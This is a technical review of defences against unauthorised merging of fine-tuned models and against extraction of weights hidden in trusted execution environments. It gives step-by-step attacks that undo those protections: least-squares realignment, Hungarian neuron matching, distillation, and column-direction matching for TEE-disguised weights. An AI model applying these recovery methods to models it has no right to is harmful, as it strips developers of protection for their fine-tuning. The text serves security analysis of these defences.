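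MergeBarrier's secret matrix is orthogonal, so the Kabsch algorithm would have been a sensible way to attack it. Li and colleagues did not try it, although they assume an attacker who has the base model and has read the papers on the defence. Their attacker replaces the converted MLPs with the base model's and leaves the attention layers unchanged. Their own comparison of the scheme's two halves suggested that this attack was too weak. When they converted only the MLPs, merged models kept about 87% of their unprotected accuracy under the attack, so most of the protection came from the orthogonal matrix, which nobody had yet tried to align.

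### The Anchor-Guided Attack

In June 2026, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, presented an attack that allows any invertible matrix. They had noticed that a model's task vector $\tau$ is typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than its base weights. For a secret matrix $A$, the protected weights are

$$W^p = (W_{\text{pre}} + \tau)A = W_{\text{pre}}A + \tau A \approx W_{\text{pre}}A$$

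The attacker has both $W^p$ and $W_{\text{pre}}$, so finding a matrix $T$ that undoes $A$ is an ordinary regression problem. Least squares gives the answer in one step:

$$T^{*} = \arg\min_T \lVert W^p T - W_{\text{pre}} \rVert^2 = \bigl((W^p)^{\top} W^p\bigr)^{-1} (W^p)^{\top} W_{\text{pre}}$$

The recovered weights are $W^a = W^p T^{*}$. The same method works whether $A$ was diagonal, orthogonal or something more general, so the attacker needn't know which scheme the developer used. Guo and colleagues solve for the query, key, value and output matrices separately, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the developer paired them either.

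For the MLP, the attacker computes the cosine similarity between every neuron in the protected layer and every neuron in the base model's layer. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. ViT-B/32 has 3,072 neurons per layer, which allows far too many orders to check individually, but the algorithm's running time grows only roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. The attacker reorders the first layer's neurons according to the matching and rearranges the biases and the second layer to correspond.

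Neither method applies to MergeBarrier's converted MLPs, so Guo and colleagues replace them with the base model's MLPs, losing any fine-tuning the developer had done on them.

The researchers protected one model at a time, merged it with unprotected models for other tasks, and measured accuracy on the protected model's task. The table gives averages over the tasks. For Qwen2-7B, an open language model, the score combines results from tests of instruction following, mathematics and programming.

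| Model | Protection | Merged accuracy, no attack (%) | After the attack (%) | Without protection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | PaRaMS | 5.49 | 66.39 | 67.23 |
| ViT-B/32 | MergeLock | 5.10 | 66.39 | 67.23 |
| ViT-B/32 | MergeBarrier | 29.32 | 60.80 | 67.23 |
| ViT-B/32 | All three combined | 4.16 | 60.66 | 67.23 |
| ViT-L/14 | MergeLock | 4.27 | 82.72 | 84.58 |
| ViT-L/14 | MergeBarrier | 7.00 | 80.05 | 84.58 |
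| GPT-2 | MergeLock | 54.80 | 67.38 | 68.79 |
| GPT-2 | MergeBarrier | 50.69 | 59.86 | 68.79 |
| Qwen2-7B | MergeLock | 2.26 | 49.01 | 49.10 |
| Qwen2-7B | MergeBarrier | 15.80 | 47.09 | 49.10 |

MergeLock, which had looked safe against rotations, did no better than PaRaMS. On ViT-B/32, the attack recovered 98.6% of the accuracy MergeLock had removed. Results were similar with two more elaborate merging methods. With one, the attack raised accuracy from 4.85% to 78.36%, compared with 79.16% for an unprotected merge.

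Combining the schemes did not help either. PaRaMS and MergeLock together gave 66.39% after the attack, the same as each alone, and adding both to MergeBarrier barely changed its result.

MergeBarrier held up best on GPT-2, where the attack recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. On one of the seven GPT-2 tasks, judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive, the attack lowered accuracy further, from 56.99% to 52.64%.

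### What least squares recovers

Guo and colleagues prove that the recovered attention weights are never further from the original fine-tuned weights than the length of the task vector:

$$\lVert W^a - W_{\text{ft}} \rVert \le \lVert \tau \rVert$$

This bound is too weak to explain why the attack is so effective, though they take it as the reason because the task vector is tiny compared with the weights. An attacker who ignores the protected model and returns the base model also meets the bound, with an error of exactly $\lVert W_{\text{pre}} - W_{\text{ft}} \rVert = \lVert \tau \rVert$. Merging uses task vectors, and the base model's task vector is zero, so this attacker has recovered nothing to merge. The theorem is therefore compatible with a failed attack, and the evidence that this one works comes from the experiments.

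One can say more by following the algebra of their proof a little further. Substituting $W^p = W_{\text{ft}}A$ into the formula for $T^{*}$ makes $A$ cancel and leaves

$$W^a = \Pi\, W_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \Pi = W_{\text{ft}}\bigl(W_{\text{ft}}^{\top} W_{\text{ft}}\bigr)^{-1} W_{\text{ft}}^{\top}$$

The matrix $\Pi$ projects onto the column space of the fine-tuned weights, which is the set of all vectors one can make by scaling and adding their columns. Projecting $W_{\text{ft}}$ onto its own column space changes nothing. Since $W_{\text{pre}} = W_{\text{ft}} - \tau$, it follows that $W^a = W_{\text{ft}} - \Pi\tau$. Subtracting the base weights gives the task vector that the attacker ends up with:

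$$W^a - W_{\text{pre}} = \tau - \Pi\tau = (I - \Pi)\,\tau$$

The attack keeps only the part of the task vector that lies outside the column space of the fine-tuned weights.

A single column of three weights is enough to see this happen. Take base weights (10, 0, 0) and a task vector (0.1, 0.2, 0), so that the fine-tuned weights are (10.1, 0.2, 0). The developer multiplies them by a secret 5 and publishes (50.5, 1, 0). Least squares looks for the number that brings this closest to (10, 0, 0):

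$$T^{*} = \frac{50.5 \times 10}{50.5^2 + 1^2} = \frac{505}{2551.25} \approx 0.1979$$

The correct multiplier is 0.2. Multiplying the published weights by 0.1979 gives about (9.996, 0.198, 0), and subtracting the base leaves a recovered task vector of (−0.004, 0.198, 0). The attacker recovers almost all of the 0.2 component, which points in a new direction, but none of the 0.1 component, which only made the column longer. An attacker who looks at that column alone can't avoid this loss, because lengthening the column by 1% has the same effect as changing the secret number from 5 to 5.05. The error is about 0.104, below the theorem's limit of 0.224.

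With 64 columns instead of one, the attack loses any fine-tuning that only rescaled or remixed the existing columns. The size of the loss depends on the shape of the matrix. In ViT-B/32, the columns of a single head span 64 of the 768 available dimensions. If the task vector is spread evenly over all 768, the attack loses one twelfth of its squared length and keeps about 96% of its length. If fine-tuning mostly remixed the existing columns, the loss would be larger. Guo and colleagues don't measure the loss.

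With an invertible square matrix, however, least squares recovers none of the fine-tuning. The columns of an invertible 768 × 768 matrix span the whole space, so $\Pi$ is the identity and $W^a = W_{\text{pre}}$. Least squares then fits the base weights perfectly and returns them. The query weights of all 12 heads in a ViT-B/32 block together form a 768 × 768 matrix, so the attack recovers some of the fine-tuning only if it treats each head separately.

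Guo and colleagues do not say whether their attack works head by head. They call the regression overdetermined, meaning that it has more equations than unknowns, which fits tall single-head matrices. But their proof requires only that a matrix have at least as many rows as columns, so it also allows square ones. They also write the secret matrix on the left of the output matrix and the correction on the right, so a working version has to transpose the output matrix first. Some indirect evidence suggests that the attack does work head by head. After attacking MergeLock-protected models, Guo and colleagues tested them without merging and got an average of 88.80%, against 88.81% for the originals. If the attention layers had fully reverted to the base model's, the average would probably have dropped more.

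The algebra makes another prediction that one can check. The secret matrix does not appear in $\Pi W_{\text{pre}}$, so the attack should recover the same attention weights from any scheme. With simple task arithmetic on ViT-B/32, the results for PaRaMS and MergeLock indeed agree to within 0.02 points on each of the eight tasks, and this also explains why combining schemes achieves nothing. (The agreement is looser with the other merging methods, where single tasks differ by up to 2.4 points.)

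Guo and colleagues say that they applied the attack to every model in a merge without regard to which were protected, but their reported accuracies don't quite fit this. If they had, every merge would contain the same recovered weights whichever of the eight models was protected, and its average accuracy over all eight tasks would equal the 66.39% in the table. They instead report an average of about 67.17%, with values from 67.02% to 67.38% depending on which model had MergeLock or PaRaMS. Those numbers look more like the result of attacking only the protected model. The difference is less than a point, so it doesn't change the conclusion about the protections, but it slightly weakens the support for the claim that the attacker need not know which models are protected.

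### Matching neurons, and the converted MLPs

The theory behind the neuron matching is sounder. Let $\delta$ be the smallest distance between the base layer and any reordered copy of it. The correct order leaves an error of $\lVert\tau\rVert$, and any wrong order leaves at least $\delta - \lVert\tau\rVert$. The correct order therefore wins whenever

$$\lVert \tau \rVert < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta$$

and the attacker recovers the MLP exactly, with no loss of fine-tuning.

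This condition is stricter than it looks, although Guo and colleagues say that real models easily satisfy it. The left side adds up the changes to all 3,072 neurons in a layer, while the smallest reordering on the right swaps only the two most similar neurons. A much weaker condition is enough for the attacker. If each neuron has moved less than half the distance to its nearest neighbour in the base model, then each is still closest to its own old position, and no other matching can do better. Three separate teams recovered PaRaMS almost perfectly, which suggests that fine-tuned models usually come close to meeting this weaker condition.

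MergeBarrier's converted MLPs may also be less secure than its designers believe. Li and colleagues argue that the error from truncating the Taylor expansion makes recovering $W_2$ an instance of "learning with errors", a problem that cryptographers believe is very hard and have used as the basis for encryption schemes. But this error affects the MLP's outputs, not the published matrices. According to the formula, each $\widehat{W}_n$ is exactly $W_2$ with every column multiplied by a number that depends only on the public activation function and one unknown value per neuron. The ratios between the matrices for different $n$ should reveal the unknown value, and with it the column. Guo and colleagues did not attempt this, so their 60.80% on ViT-B/32 could underestimate what an attacker can achieve.

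The least-squares attack on the attention layers probably isn't the best possible either. It allows $T$ to be any matrix, so it can absorb part of the task vector. An attacker who knows that the secret matrix is diagonal, as in PaRaMS, can fit a single number per column, as in the worked example. If the task vector is evenly spread, this loses 1/768 of the task vector's squared length instead of 1/12. Against MergeBarrier, restricting $T$ to orthogonal matrices should help in the same way. Correcting the queries with $T$ and the keys with $T^{-\top}$ would also preserve the model's outputs exactly, which the separate regressions do not.

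### What the attacker gains from the protected weights

The experiments lack a comparison that would show how much the attack extracts from the protected model. Merging in a protected model also damages performance on the other tasks. With a MergeLock-protected model included, average accuracy over all eight ViT-B/32 tasks fell from 67.23% to 4.92%. Part of what the attack restores is therefore performance that the free-rider would have kept by leaving the protected model out. Guo and colleagues do not report the accuracy of a merge without the protected weights, which is the black-box baseline in this setting. They also do not report what happens if the attacker replaces the protected attention layers with the base model's.

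This matters most for Qwen2-7B, which could solve school mathematics problems and write short programs before it was fine-tuned, so much of the recovered score of 49.01 might come from the base model. CLIP models can also classify many kinds of images without fine-tuning, so their baseline is above random guessing too.

In some cases, though, the attacker clearly has the developer's fine-tuning. MergeLock leaves the MLPs untouched, so the attacker has all of the fine-tuning there from the start. Against PaRaMS, the matching restores the MLPs exactly if it finds the correct order. Recovery is uncertain in the attention layers, where anything from nearly full recovery to none is consistent with the algebra.

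The distinction does little to help a developer who wants to stop free-riders, because the free-rider still gets a merged model about as accurate as one made from the unprotected weights. If the base model's attention layers work just as well in the merge, the protected ones held little worth protecting.

### What the attack costs

The attack uses no examples, so the recovery ratio for data is zero. Guo and colleagues don't report running times, but one can estimate the computation from the matrix sizes.

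For each attention-head matrix in ViT-B/32, least squares takes three matrix products of about $2 \times 768 \times 64^2 \approx 6.3 \times 10^6$ operations each, plus a small amount for the inverse. The model has 12 blocks with 12 heads each and four matrices per head, so all 576 matrices take about $1.1 \times 10^{10}$ operations. Matching the neurons takes more operations, roughly $5 \times 10^{11}$ over the 12 blocks. In each block's MLP, comparing all pairs of neurons takes about $2 \times 3{,}072^2 \times 768 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{10}$ operations, and the Hungarian algorithm takes on the order of $3{,}072^3 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{10}$.

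The model's blocks contain about 85 million weights and it divides an image into 50 tokens, so by the $6ND$ rule, training it on one image takes about $2.6 \times 10^{10}$ operations. Undoing PaRaMS therefore takes about as much computation as training on 20 images, and undoing MergeLock, which needs no matching, takes less than training on one.

The same estimate for a language model the size of Qwen2-7B, with 28 blocks and almost 19,000 neurons in each MLP, is about $2.6 \times 10^{14}$ operations. The earlier example of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens took $8.4 \times 10^{22}$. The recovery ratio for computation is then

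$$R_C \approx \frac{2.6 \times 10^{14}}{8.4 \times 10^{22}} \approx 3 \times 10^{-9}$$

or three billionths. Even the modest fine-tuning run in that example, on 10 million tokens, used more than a thousand times as much computation as this attack.

Wei and colleagues measured 57 seconds to apply PaRaMS to ViT-B/32 on a workstation and 2.57 hours to fine-tune the model. Since the attacker solves much the same matching problem as the developer, undoing the protection should also take around a minute, or about 0.6% of the fine-tuning time. This share is larger than the operation count implies, probably because the Hungarian algorithm runs poorly in parallel. A free-rider who fine-tuned a replacement would need the full 2.57 hours and data similar to the developer's.

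Recovery takes few resources only if the attacker has the right base model and the fine-tuned weights have stayed close to it. After training, a developer can do very little to change either condition without changing the model's outputs.

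## What does recovery cost when the protection is built in during training?

Recovery gets harder when the developer allows the protection to change the model's outputs. The developer can then delete some of the fine-tuned weights, or fine-tune the model differently, so that no inverse transformation yields a model that merges well. The alignment attack that undid PaRaMS and MergeLock recovered at most half of the lost accuracy against two such defences, MergeGuard and Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning. However, that attack was not designed for either of them, and distillation should get around every defence of this kind for little more than the price of fine-tuning.

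### Deleting a tenth of the weights

Wei and colleagues found that an adaptive attacker could undo PaRaMS, so they added a step that sets a random 10% of the protected weights to zero. This step lowered the house-number classifier's own accuracy from 97.46% to 96.33%, and the same attack then restored the merged model's accuracy to only 64.35%, compared with 80.32% before. The merged model's accuracy was 84.13% without protection and 7.01% with protection and no attack, so the attack still recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost to protection.

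Zeroing a weight damages a merged model far more than it damages the fine-tuned model itself. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53 and the developer then sets it to zero, its entry in the task vector changes from +0.03 to −0.50, so merging subtracts a large part of the base weight.

But the attacker can spot the zeroed weights, because training almost never leaves a weight at exactly zero. PaRaMS only reorders and rescales weights, so the zeros stay zero. After realigning the weights, the attacker can fill in the missing 0.50 from the base model. The attacker loses only the fine-tuning of a random tenth of the weights. That should hardly matter, since Wei and colleagues describe a merging method, DARE, that often works well after randomly discarding 90% of a task vector. Neither they nor Guo and colleagues report trying this repair.

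Even without it, the Anchor-Guided Attack of Guo and colleagues raised average merged accuracy on ViT-B/32 from 5.50% to 64.98%, compared with 67.23% without protection. On the language model Qwen2-7B, it raised the score from 3.07 to 47.79, compared with 49.10 without protection. However, Guo and colleagues' version of the defence may have deleted less than the original. After the attack, their house-number classifier scored 97.33% by itself, a point more than Wei and colleagues got with a tenth of the weights missing.

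### Spreading the task out, then removing the largest pieces

Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*, start from an assumption behind many merging methods, which is that a few large entries in the task vector do most of the work. A method called TIES, for example, keeps only the largest entries of each task vector before combining them. Their defence, MergeGuard, first fine-tunes the model with a penalty on large weights:

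$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha \sum_{\ell} \lVert \theta^{(\ell)} \rVert^2$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary training error, $\theta^{(\ell)}$ stands for the weights of layer $\ell$, and $\alpha$ is 0.01. The penalty is meant to spread the skill over many small weights.

The second stage involves no training. The developer switches off each layer in turn, finds the tenth of the layers that the model can least do without, and leaves those alone. In the other layers, the developer selects the most significant tenth of the weights and changes them as follows:

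$$\hat\theta = \theta' - \beta\, M \odot \tau'$$

Here $\theta'$ and $\tau'$ are the weights and task vector after the first stage, and $M$ is 1 for a selected weight and 0 for any other. Chen and colleagues call $\beta$ a small perturbation factor, but they set it to 1 in their experiments. For a selected weight the formula then gives $\theta' - (\theta' - \theta_{\text{pre}}) = \theta_{\text{pre}}$, so the second stage resets about 9% of the weights to their base values. The published file doesn't contain the fine-tuning at those positions, so an attacker has no hidden perturbation to find and subtract.

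On ViT-L/14, MergeGuard lowered the average accuracy of eight-task merges from 84.47% to 40.26%. The protected models' own accuracy fell from 94.1% to 92.4% on average, with losses of more than four points on the datasets of car models and satellite photographs. Choosing which weights to reset took between 52 minutes and more than nine hours, depending on the dataset.

Chen and colleagues also report that MergeGuard disrupts merging more than PaRaMS does, but their figures for PaRaMS look wrong. In their test, merges with a PaRaMS-protected ViT-L/14 averaged 63%. With the same model and eight datasets, Guo and colleagues measured 6% for PaRaMS and 43% for MergeGuard.

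MergeGuard has nominally faced two attacks designed for it, both by its own developers. The first, Unmask, merges the models as usual and then subtracts a scaled copy of the protected model. With $\lambda$ as the merging scale and $\tau_i$ as the task vectors of the other models, this gives

$$\theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda\Bigl(\hat\tau + \sum_i \tau_i\Bigr) - \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{pre}} + \hat\tau) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda \sum_i \tau_i$$

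The protected model's task vector $\hat\tau$ cancels completely, so Unmask discards the skill the attacker wants and could not have recovered it. Unmask scored 64.64%, about the same as the base model's 65.12% without fine-tuning.

The second attack, GradErase, uses a little training data to estimate the direction in which MergeGuard moved the weights, then retrains while blocking any movement in that direction. It reached 51.77%, which is 13 points below the untouched base model even though the attack trains on examples of the task, so it was probably a poor attack. Neither result is much evidence that MergeGuard is hard to undo.

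### Pushing the weights away from the base model

Guo and colleagues also designed a defence against their own attack. The Anchor-Guided Attack depends on fine-tuning having moved the weights very little. Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning breaks that assumption by adding a penalty for staying close:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_{\text{dist}} \sum_{\theta} \max\bigl(0,\; \rho\,\lVert\theta_{\text{pre}}\rVert - \lVert\theta - \theta_{\text{pre}}\rVert\bigr)$$

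The sum covers only the attention matrices, because the attack matches MLP neurons by direction and ignores their length. The margin $\rho$ is 0.05, so if a base matrix has length 100, the penalty is 4 when fine-tuning has moved it by 1 and zero once it has moved by 5.

The published formula has "min" where this one has "max", but the "min" must be a mistake. With "min", the extra term would be zero up to a distance of 5 and −3 at a distance of 8. Training would then not push the distance toward the margin, but would keep increasing it without limit once it was past the margin. Guo and colleagues describe the opposite, a push that stops at a set boundary.

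After fine-tuning, the developer multiplies the attention weights by secret invertible matrices, much as in MergeLock. The 5% margin makes the task vector 5 to 50 times longer than usual, and the bound on the attack's error grows by the same factor.

The table shows how both defences performed against the Anchor-Guided Attack. The merged figures are averages over the protected tasks, and all come from Guo and colleagues.

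| Model | Protection | Standalone accuracy (%) | Merged, no attack (%) | Merged, after the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | None | 88.81 | 67.23 | – |
| ViT-B/32 | MergeGuard | 86.31 | 33.97 | 50.56 |
| ViT-B/32 | Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning | 88.11 | 4.63 | 27.42 |
| ViT-L/14 | None | 94.31 | 84.58 | – |
| ViT-L/14 | MergeGuard | 90.19 | 43.41 | 63.60 |
| ViT-L/14 | Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning | 93.69 | 4.53 | 29.26 |
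| GPT-2 | None | 81.94 | 68.79 | – |
| GPT-2 | Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning | 80.95 | 52.27 | 54.91 |

On ViT-B/32, the attack recovered on average half of the accuracy that MergeGuard had removed. Recovery was almost complete for satellite photographs, aerial scenes and textures, but accuracy on handwritten digits reached only 49.04%, compared with 97.55% without protection.

The attack helps even though MergeGuard uses no secret matrix, probably because the penalty on large weights shrinks them towards zero. Part of the task vector would then be a scaled-down copy of the base weights, which least squares removes. The attack doesn't correct for shrinkage in the MLPs, so an attacker who also fitted a scaling factor for each neuron might do better.

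The attack recovered 36% of the loss caused by Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning on ViT-B/32, but the merged model still did worse than the base model without fine-tuning. Jang and colleagues tested that base model on seven of the same eight tasks, where it averaged 45.8%. After the attack, merges with models protected by Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning averaged 25.9% on those seven tasks, and merges with models protected by MergeGuard averaged 51.2%. On ViT-L/14, both defences left the attacker below the base model's 65.12%. The two teams' test images may differ slightly. A free-rider with no better attack would do better to leave the protected model out.

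Still, this defence has been tested only against the attack it was built to resist. Guo and colleagues do not report how well the repelled model merges before they apply the secret matrices. That figure is the most any alignment attack could recover, so without it we cannot tell whether their attack failed or nearly succeeded. Raising the margin $\rho$ from 0.02 to 0.08 also lowered the attack's result only from 28.75% to 26.36%. If the length of the task vector were the whole explanation, quadrupling the margin should have made more difference. An obvious next attack would correct the query and key matrices together.

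### A model that works only at full strength

Function-preserving transformations do not suit developers who publish only an adapter, because a transformation applied to the adapter alone does not cancel when the base weights stay unchanged. Jang and colleagues tested MergeLock and PaRaMS on adapters. Adapters with MergeLock scored 6.25% on average by themselves, and adapters with PaRaMS merged as well as unprotected ones. Jang and colleagues' own method, Trap², builds the protection into the update during fine-tuning, so it applies to both adapters and full models.

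Trap² goes after the assumption that an update still works when someone weakens it. Averaging four models uses a quarter of each task vector, and a normal fine-tuned model tolerates this fairly well. Trap² trains the update $\Delta W$ to minimise

$$J(\Delta W) = L(W_0 + \Delta W) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_s\bigl[\,w(s)\, L(W_0 + s\,\Delta W)\,\bigr]$$

where $W_0$ is the base model and $L$ the error on the task. The first term keeps the error low at full strength. In the second, $s$ is a random strength between 0.05 and 2, excluding values within 0.05 of 1. Because of the minus sign, training makes the error at those strengths as large as it can. The weighting $w(s) = 1/s$ compensates for weak training signals at small $s$, and $\lambda$ is 0.01 or 0.001, chosen separately for each task.

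With the protection, each training step takes 1.72 times as long as usual. The protected ViT-B/32 adapters were as accurate as ordinary ones (88.13% against 88.12%). When Jang and colleagues merged one of them with seven unprotected adapters by simple addition, average accuracy across the eight tasks was 23.12%. Eight unprotected adapters merged the same way averaged 48.27%, and the base model averaged 42.48%. They also let the attacker search for the best merging scale and tried 13 combinations of merging methods, the best of which reached 41.60%. In a similar test on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, merged models answered school mathematics problems with long strings of repeated symbols.

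They also tested recovery when the attacker has 64 images per task. One method, ProDistill, learns a separate merging coefficient for every weight so that the merged model's internal activations resemble those of the individual models. It reached 49.15%, compared with 73.82% without protection. Ordinary fine-tuning of the merged model reached 45.50%, compared with 56.86% without protection. The base model scored 42.48%, so protection cut each method's gain over it to about a fifth.

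Results again varied widely around the average, depending on which classifier was protected. ProDistill reached 70.73%, nearly the unprotected level, when the texture classifier was protected, but only 20.39% when the traffic-sign classifier was. These scores cover all eight tasks, seven of them unprotected, so an attacker in the second case would have done much better by dropping the traffic-sign adapter.

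Sixty-four images is also very little data. It is 1.7% of the texture images and 0.09% of the house-number images, based on the training-set sizes that Chen and colleagues list. The test shows only that, for most tasks, the recovery ratio is above those percentages for the two methods tried. Jang and colleagues do not report results for 1,000 or 10,000 images, or for an attack designed for Trap². The natural attack would change the minus sign in the objective to a plus and retrain the protected model before merging it, so that it learns to tolerate rescaling again. This might not take much data, because the model starts out accurate.

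### Copying the model instead

With distillation, the attacker doesn't need to work out what the developer did to the weights. Wei and colleagues tried it on PaRaMS with the extra deletion step. The attacker collects unlabelled images like those the model was trained on, has the protected model label them, and fine-tunes the public base model on the result. The copy has ordinary weights, close to the base model's, and it merges normally. Merged accuracy was 82.27%, a recovery of almost 98% of the lost accuracy.

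They did not test distillation on any other defence, but it should also work on MergeGuard, Trap² and Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning, all of which leave the standalone model accurate. The attacker would inherit any loss of accuracy caused by the protection, such as MergeGuard's four-point loss on car models.

Timings on a single workstation graphics card bear out Wei and colleagues' objection that this costs more than fine-tuning a new model:

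| Step | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Merging by task arithmetic | 1.59 seconds | 5.08 seconds |
| Applying PaRaMS | 57 seconds | 173 seconds |
| Fine-tuning from the base model | 2.57 hours | 7.83 hours |
| Distilling the protected model | 3.82 hours | 11.42 hours |

Distillation took 1.49 times as long as fine-tuning on the smaller model and 1.46 times as long on the larger. An attacker who could do either would fine-tune, so the recovery ratio, which is measured against fine-tuning, cannot exceed one.

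However, an attacker could probably avoid most of the extra time. Running a model on an image takes about a third of the computation of training on it. If the protected model labels every image again on each pass through the data, distillation should take about 1.33 times as long as fine-tuning, which is not far below the measured figures. Wei and colleagues made 50 passes, so storing the labels after the first pass would cut the overhead to below 1%.

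Distilling the smaller model costs about $8 and the larger about $23, at the $2 per hour that the developers of Olmo 3 assumed for a data-centre chip. Chen and colleagues exclude distillation because they assume the free-rider is too sensitive to cost to attempt it, even when the dataset is freely available. A defence that only has to stop people who would not spend $23 faces weak opponents, although such people may do a lot of the casual merging on public repositories.

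### When labels are the scarce resource

Their other objection, that distillation needs extra data, is more serious, but Wei and colleagues are inconsistent about what data the attacker needs. In their main text they ask only for unlabelled images from the same distribution. In the appendix they say that distillation requires the developer's private training data, and conclude that it is infeasible in most cases. The method as they describe it does not need the private data. It needs inputs that resemble them, and the protected model provides the labels. (If the experiment used the original training images, fresh ones might work somewhat less well.)

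This difference determines whether an attacker could realistically fine-tune a new model instead, because fine-tuning requires labels. An attacker who already has labels saves little work by using the protected weights, and the developer loses little if they are recovered. An attacker with plenty of images but no labels can't fine-tune, but can get labels for free from the protected model.

Suppose a classifier for medical scans has as many training images as the house-number dataset, 73,257. At one minute per scan, a specialist would need more than 1,200 hours to label them all. Distillation replaces this work and takes about an hour and a quarter longer on the graphics card than fine-tuning would, which costs roughly $2.50. The recovery ratio for data is zero if it counts labelled examples, but it may be close to one if it counts images, because the attacker still needs a large collection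 of scans. A protection against merging is therefore harder to reverse when the inputs are private than when the developer contributed expert judgement about inputs that anyone can get.

For a language model, the attacker has to pay for the text that the protected model writes as well as for training on it. Since the attacker holds the weights, no company can limit the number of queries or charge for them. By the same counting rule as before, producing a token takes about $2N$ operations and training a copy of equal size on it takes $6N$, so distillation on $D$ tokens takes

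$$C_{\text{distil}} \approx 8ND$$

For the earlier model with 7 billion parameters, copying a skill using 10 million tokens of text would take $5.6 \times 10^{17}$ operations. Training the model from scratch takes $8.4 \times 10^{22}$, so the recovery ratio is about 0.000007. If the attacker needed a billion tokens, as much text as the developer used for fine-tuning, the ratio would be about 0.0007. Both ratios hold only if the text is enough to copy the skill. They also understate the running time, because generating text one token at a time uses the hardware less efficiently than training does.

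These ratios are low only because a public base model already provides everything except the developer's added skill. Without a comparable base, Sakamoto and colleagues' higher estimate applies, and distillation costs about as much as pretraining.

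## Can hidden weights be recovered from a device that runs the model?

An attacker can usually recover hidden weights if the developer fine-tuned the model from a public base. A developer who ships a model inside a customer's phone, car or workstation can keep the real weights in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and expose only a disguised copy to the rest of the device. Since 2025, three attacks have undone the common disguises well enough to produce models about as accurate as the original. They needed at most 1% of the developer's task data, and one needed none. A newer disguise has held so far, but it has been tested only against an attack designed for older ones.

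### Why the weights leave the TEE

If the whole model ran inside a TEE, the device's owner would never see the weights. On ordinary devices this is too slow, because their TEEs have little memory and no graphics processor. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) timed GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, on a desktop computer with Intel's SGX. The model took 23.3 seconds per input when it ran entirely inside SGX, and 4.3 seconds when SGX passed the heavy arithmetic to a graphics card without disguising the weights. *LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a 112-fold slowdown for inference inside a TEE.

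Server hardware no longer has this problem. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), the TEE mode of NVIDIA's Hopper chips adds less than 7% overhead to most language-model queries, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) benchmarked Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters in server TEEs. But customers' devices rarely contain such chips. In *TZ-LLM* (2026), Wang, Shi and colleagues propose a way to protect language models on phones with Arm's TrustZone, and they name memory as one of the main obstacles.

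Most schemes therefore split the work between the TEE and the graphics card, whose memory the owner can read. Wang, Dong and colleagues estimate that multiplying data by weight matrices takes about 66% of a transformer's operations and comparing tokens with each other about 25%. The other steps, such as normalisation, take less than 8%. The TEE does these smaller steps, and the graphics card does the large multiplications. For an input $X$ and a weight matrix $W$, the TEE releases a disguised matrix $\widetilde{W}$, receives $X\widetilde{W}$, and corrects the result to $XW$.

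The correction has to take little computation. Adding a matrix $R$ of random numbers would hide $W$ very well, but the TEE would then have to subtract $XR$, which takes as much work to compute as $XW$. The disguise therefore needs some regular structure that makes it easy to undo, and an attacker can look for that structure.

### Four ways to disguise a matrix

Zhou and colleagues show that seven published schemes disguise their matrices with only four operations.

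| Operation | Released matrix | What the TEE does afterwards | Schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mask: change a few entries | $W + S$ | Subtracts $XS$ | NNSplitter |
| Low-rank mask: add a matrix built from a few directions | $W + L$ | Subtracts $XL$ | LoRO |
| Column permutation: reorder the columns | $W\Pi$ | Restores the order | TransLinkGuard |
| Column scaling: multiply each column by a number | $WD$ | Divides by the numbers | Soter, TSQP |

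NNSplitter changes only about 0.002% of the weights and stores the originals in the TEE. Soter multiplies a whole weight matrix by one secret number and keeps a fifth of the weights inside the TEE. LoRO's low-rank mask $L$ changes every weight, but $L$ is the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one, so the TEE can compute $XL$ quickly in two steps. ArrowCloak, which Wang, Dong and colleagues proposed, combines a low-rank mask with scaling and permutation.

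If $X = (1, 2)$ and the matrix has columns (3, 0) and (1, 4), the correct output is (3, 9). The TEE multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 10, swaps them, and releases (10, 40) and (6, 0). The graphics card returns (90, 6). The TEE swaps these to (6, 90), divides by 2 and 10, and gets (3, 9). With 768 columns, the graphics card does 768 multiplications for every division in the TEE.

Using all four operations gives

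$$\widetilde{W} = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi$$

A developer can apply them in any order and as often as the TEE's resources allow, but the result always reduces to this form. For instance, two permutations in a row amount to one permutation, and scaling and reordering the columns of a low-rank mask leaves it low-rank. Extra rounds can therefore only make $S$ denser or raise the rank of $L$. An attack on the general form applies to every scheme in the table.

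### Columns keep their direction

Each column of a weight matrix is a vector in a space with 768 or more dimensions. Permutation changes the order of these vectors and scaling changes their lengths, but neither changes their directions. A sparse mask alters so few entries that the directions barely change. A low-rank mask can change them a lot, but only within a few dimensions.

Fine-tuning also barely changes the direction of a weight column. Wang, Dong and colleagues measured this with cosine distance, which is 0 for columns pointing the same way and 1 for columns at right angles. The average distance between a fine-tuned column and the same column in the base model was 0.0006, or about 2 degrees. The second-closest base column was at 0.80, or nearly 80 degrees. An attacker who sees a fine-tuned column's direction can therefore match it to its base column with little risk of error.

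Suppose the base model's columns in the example are (2.9, 0.1) and (1.1, 3.9). The released column (10, 40) has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with the first and 0.9996 with the second, so it must correspond to the second. Shrinking it to the length of that base column gives about (0.98, 3.93), close to the true (1, 4). The attacker has recovered the direction exactly, including any change from fine-tuning, but the length is slightly off.

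### From ArrowMatch to ArrowRevelio

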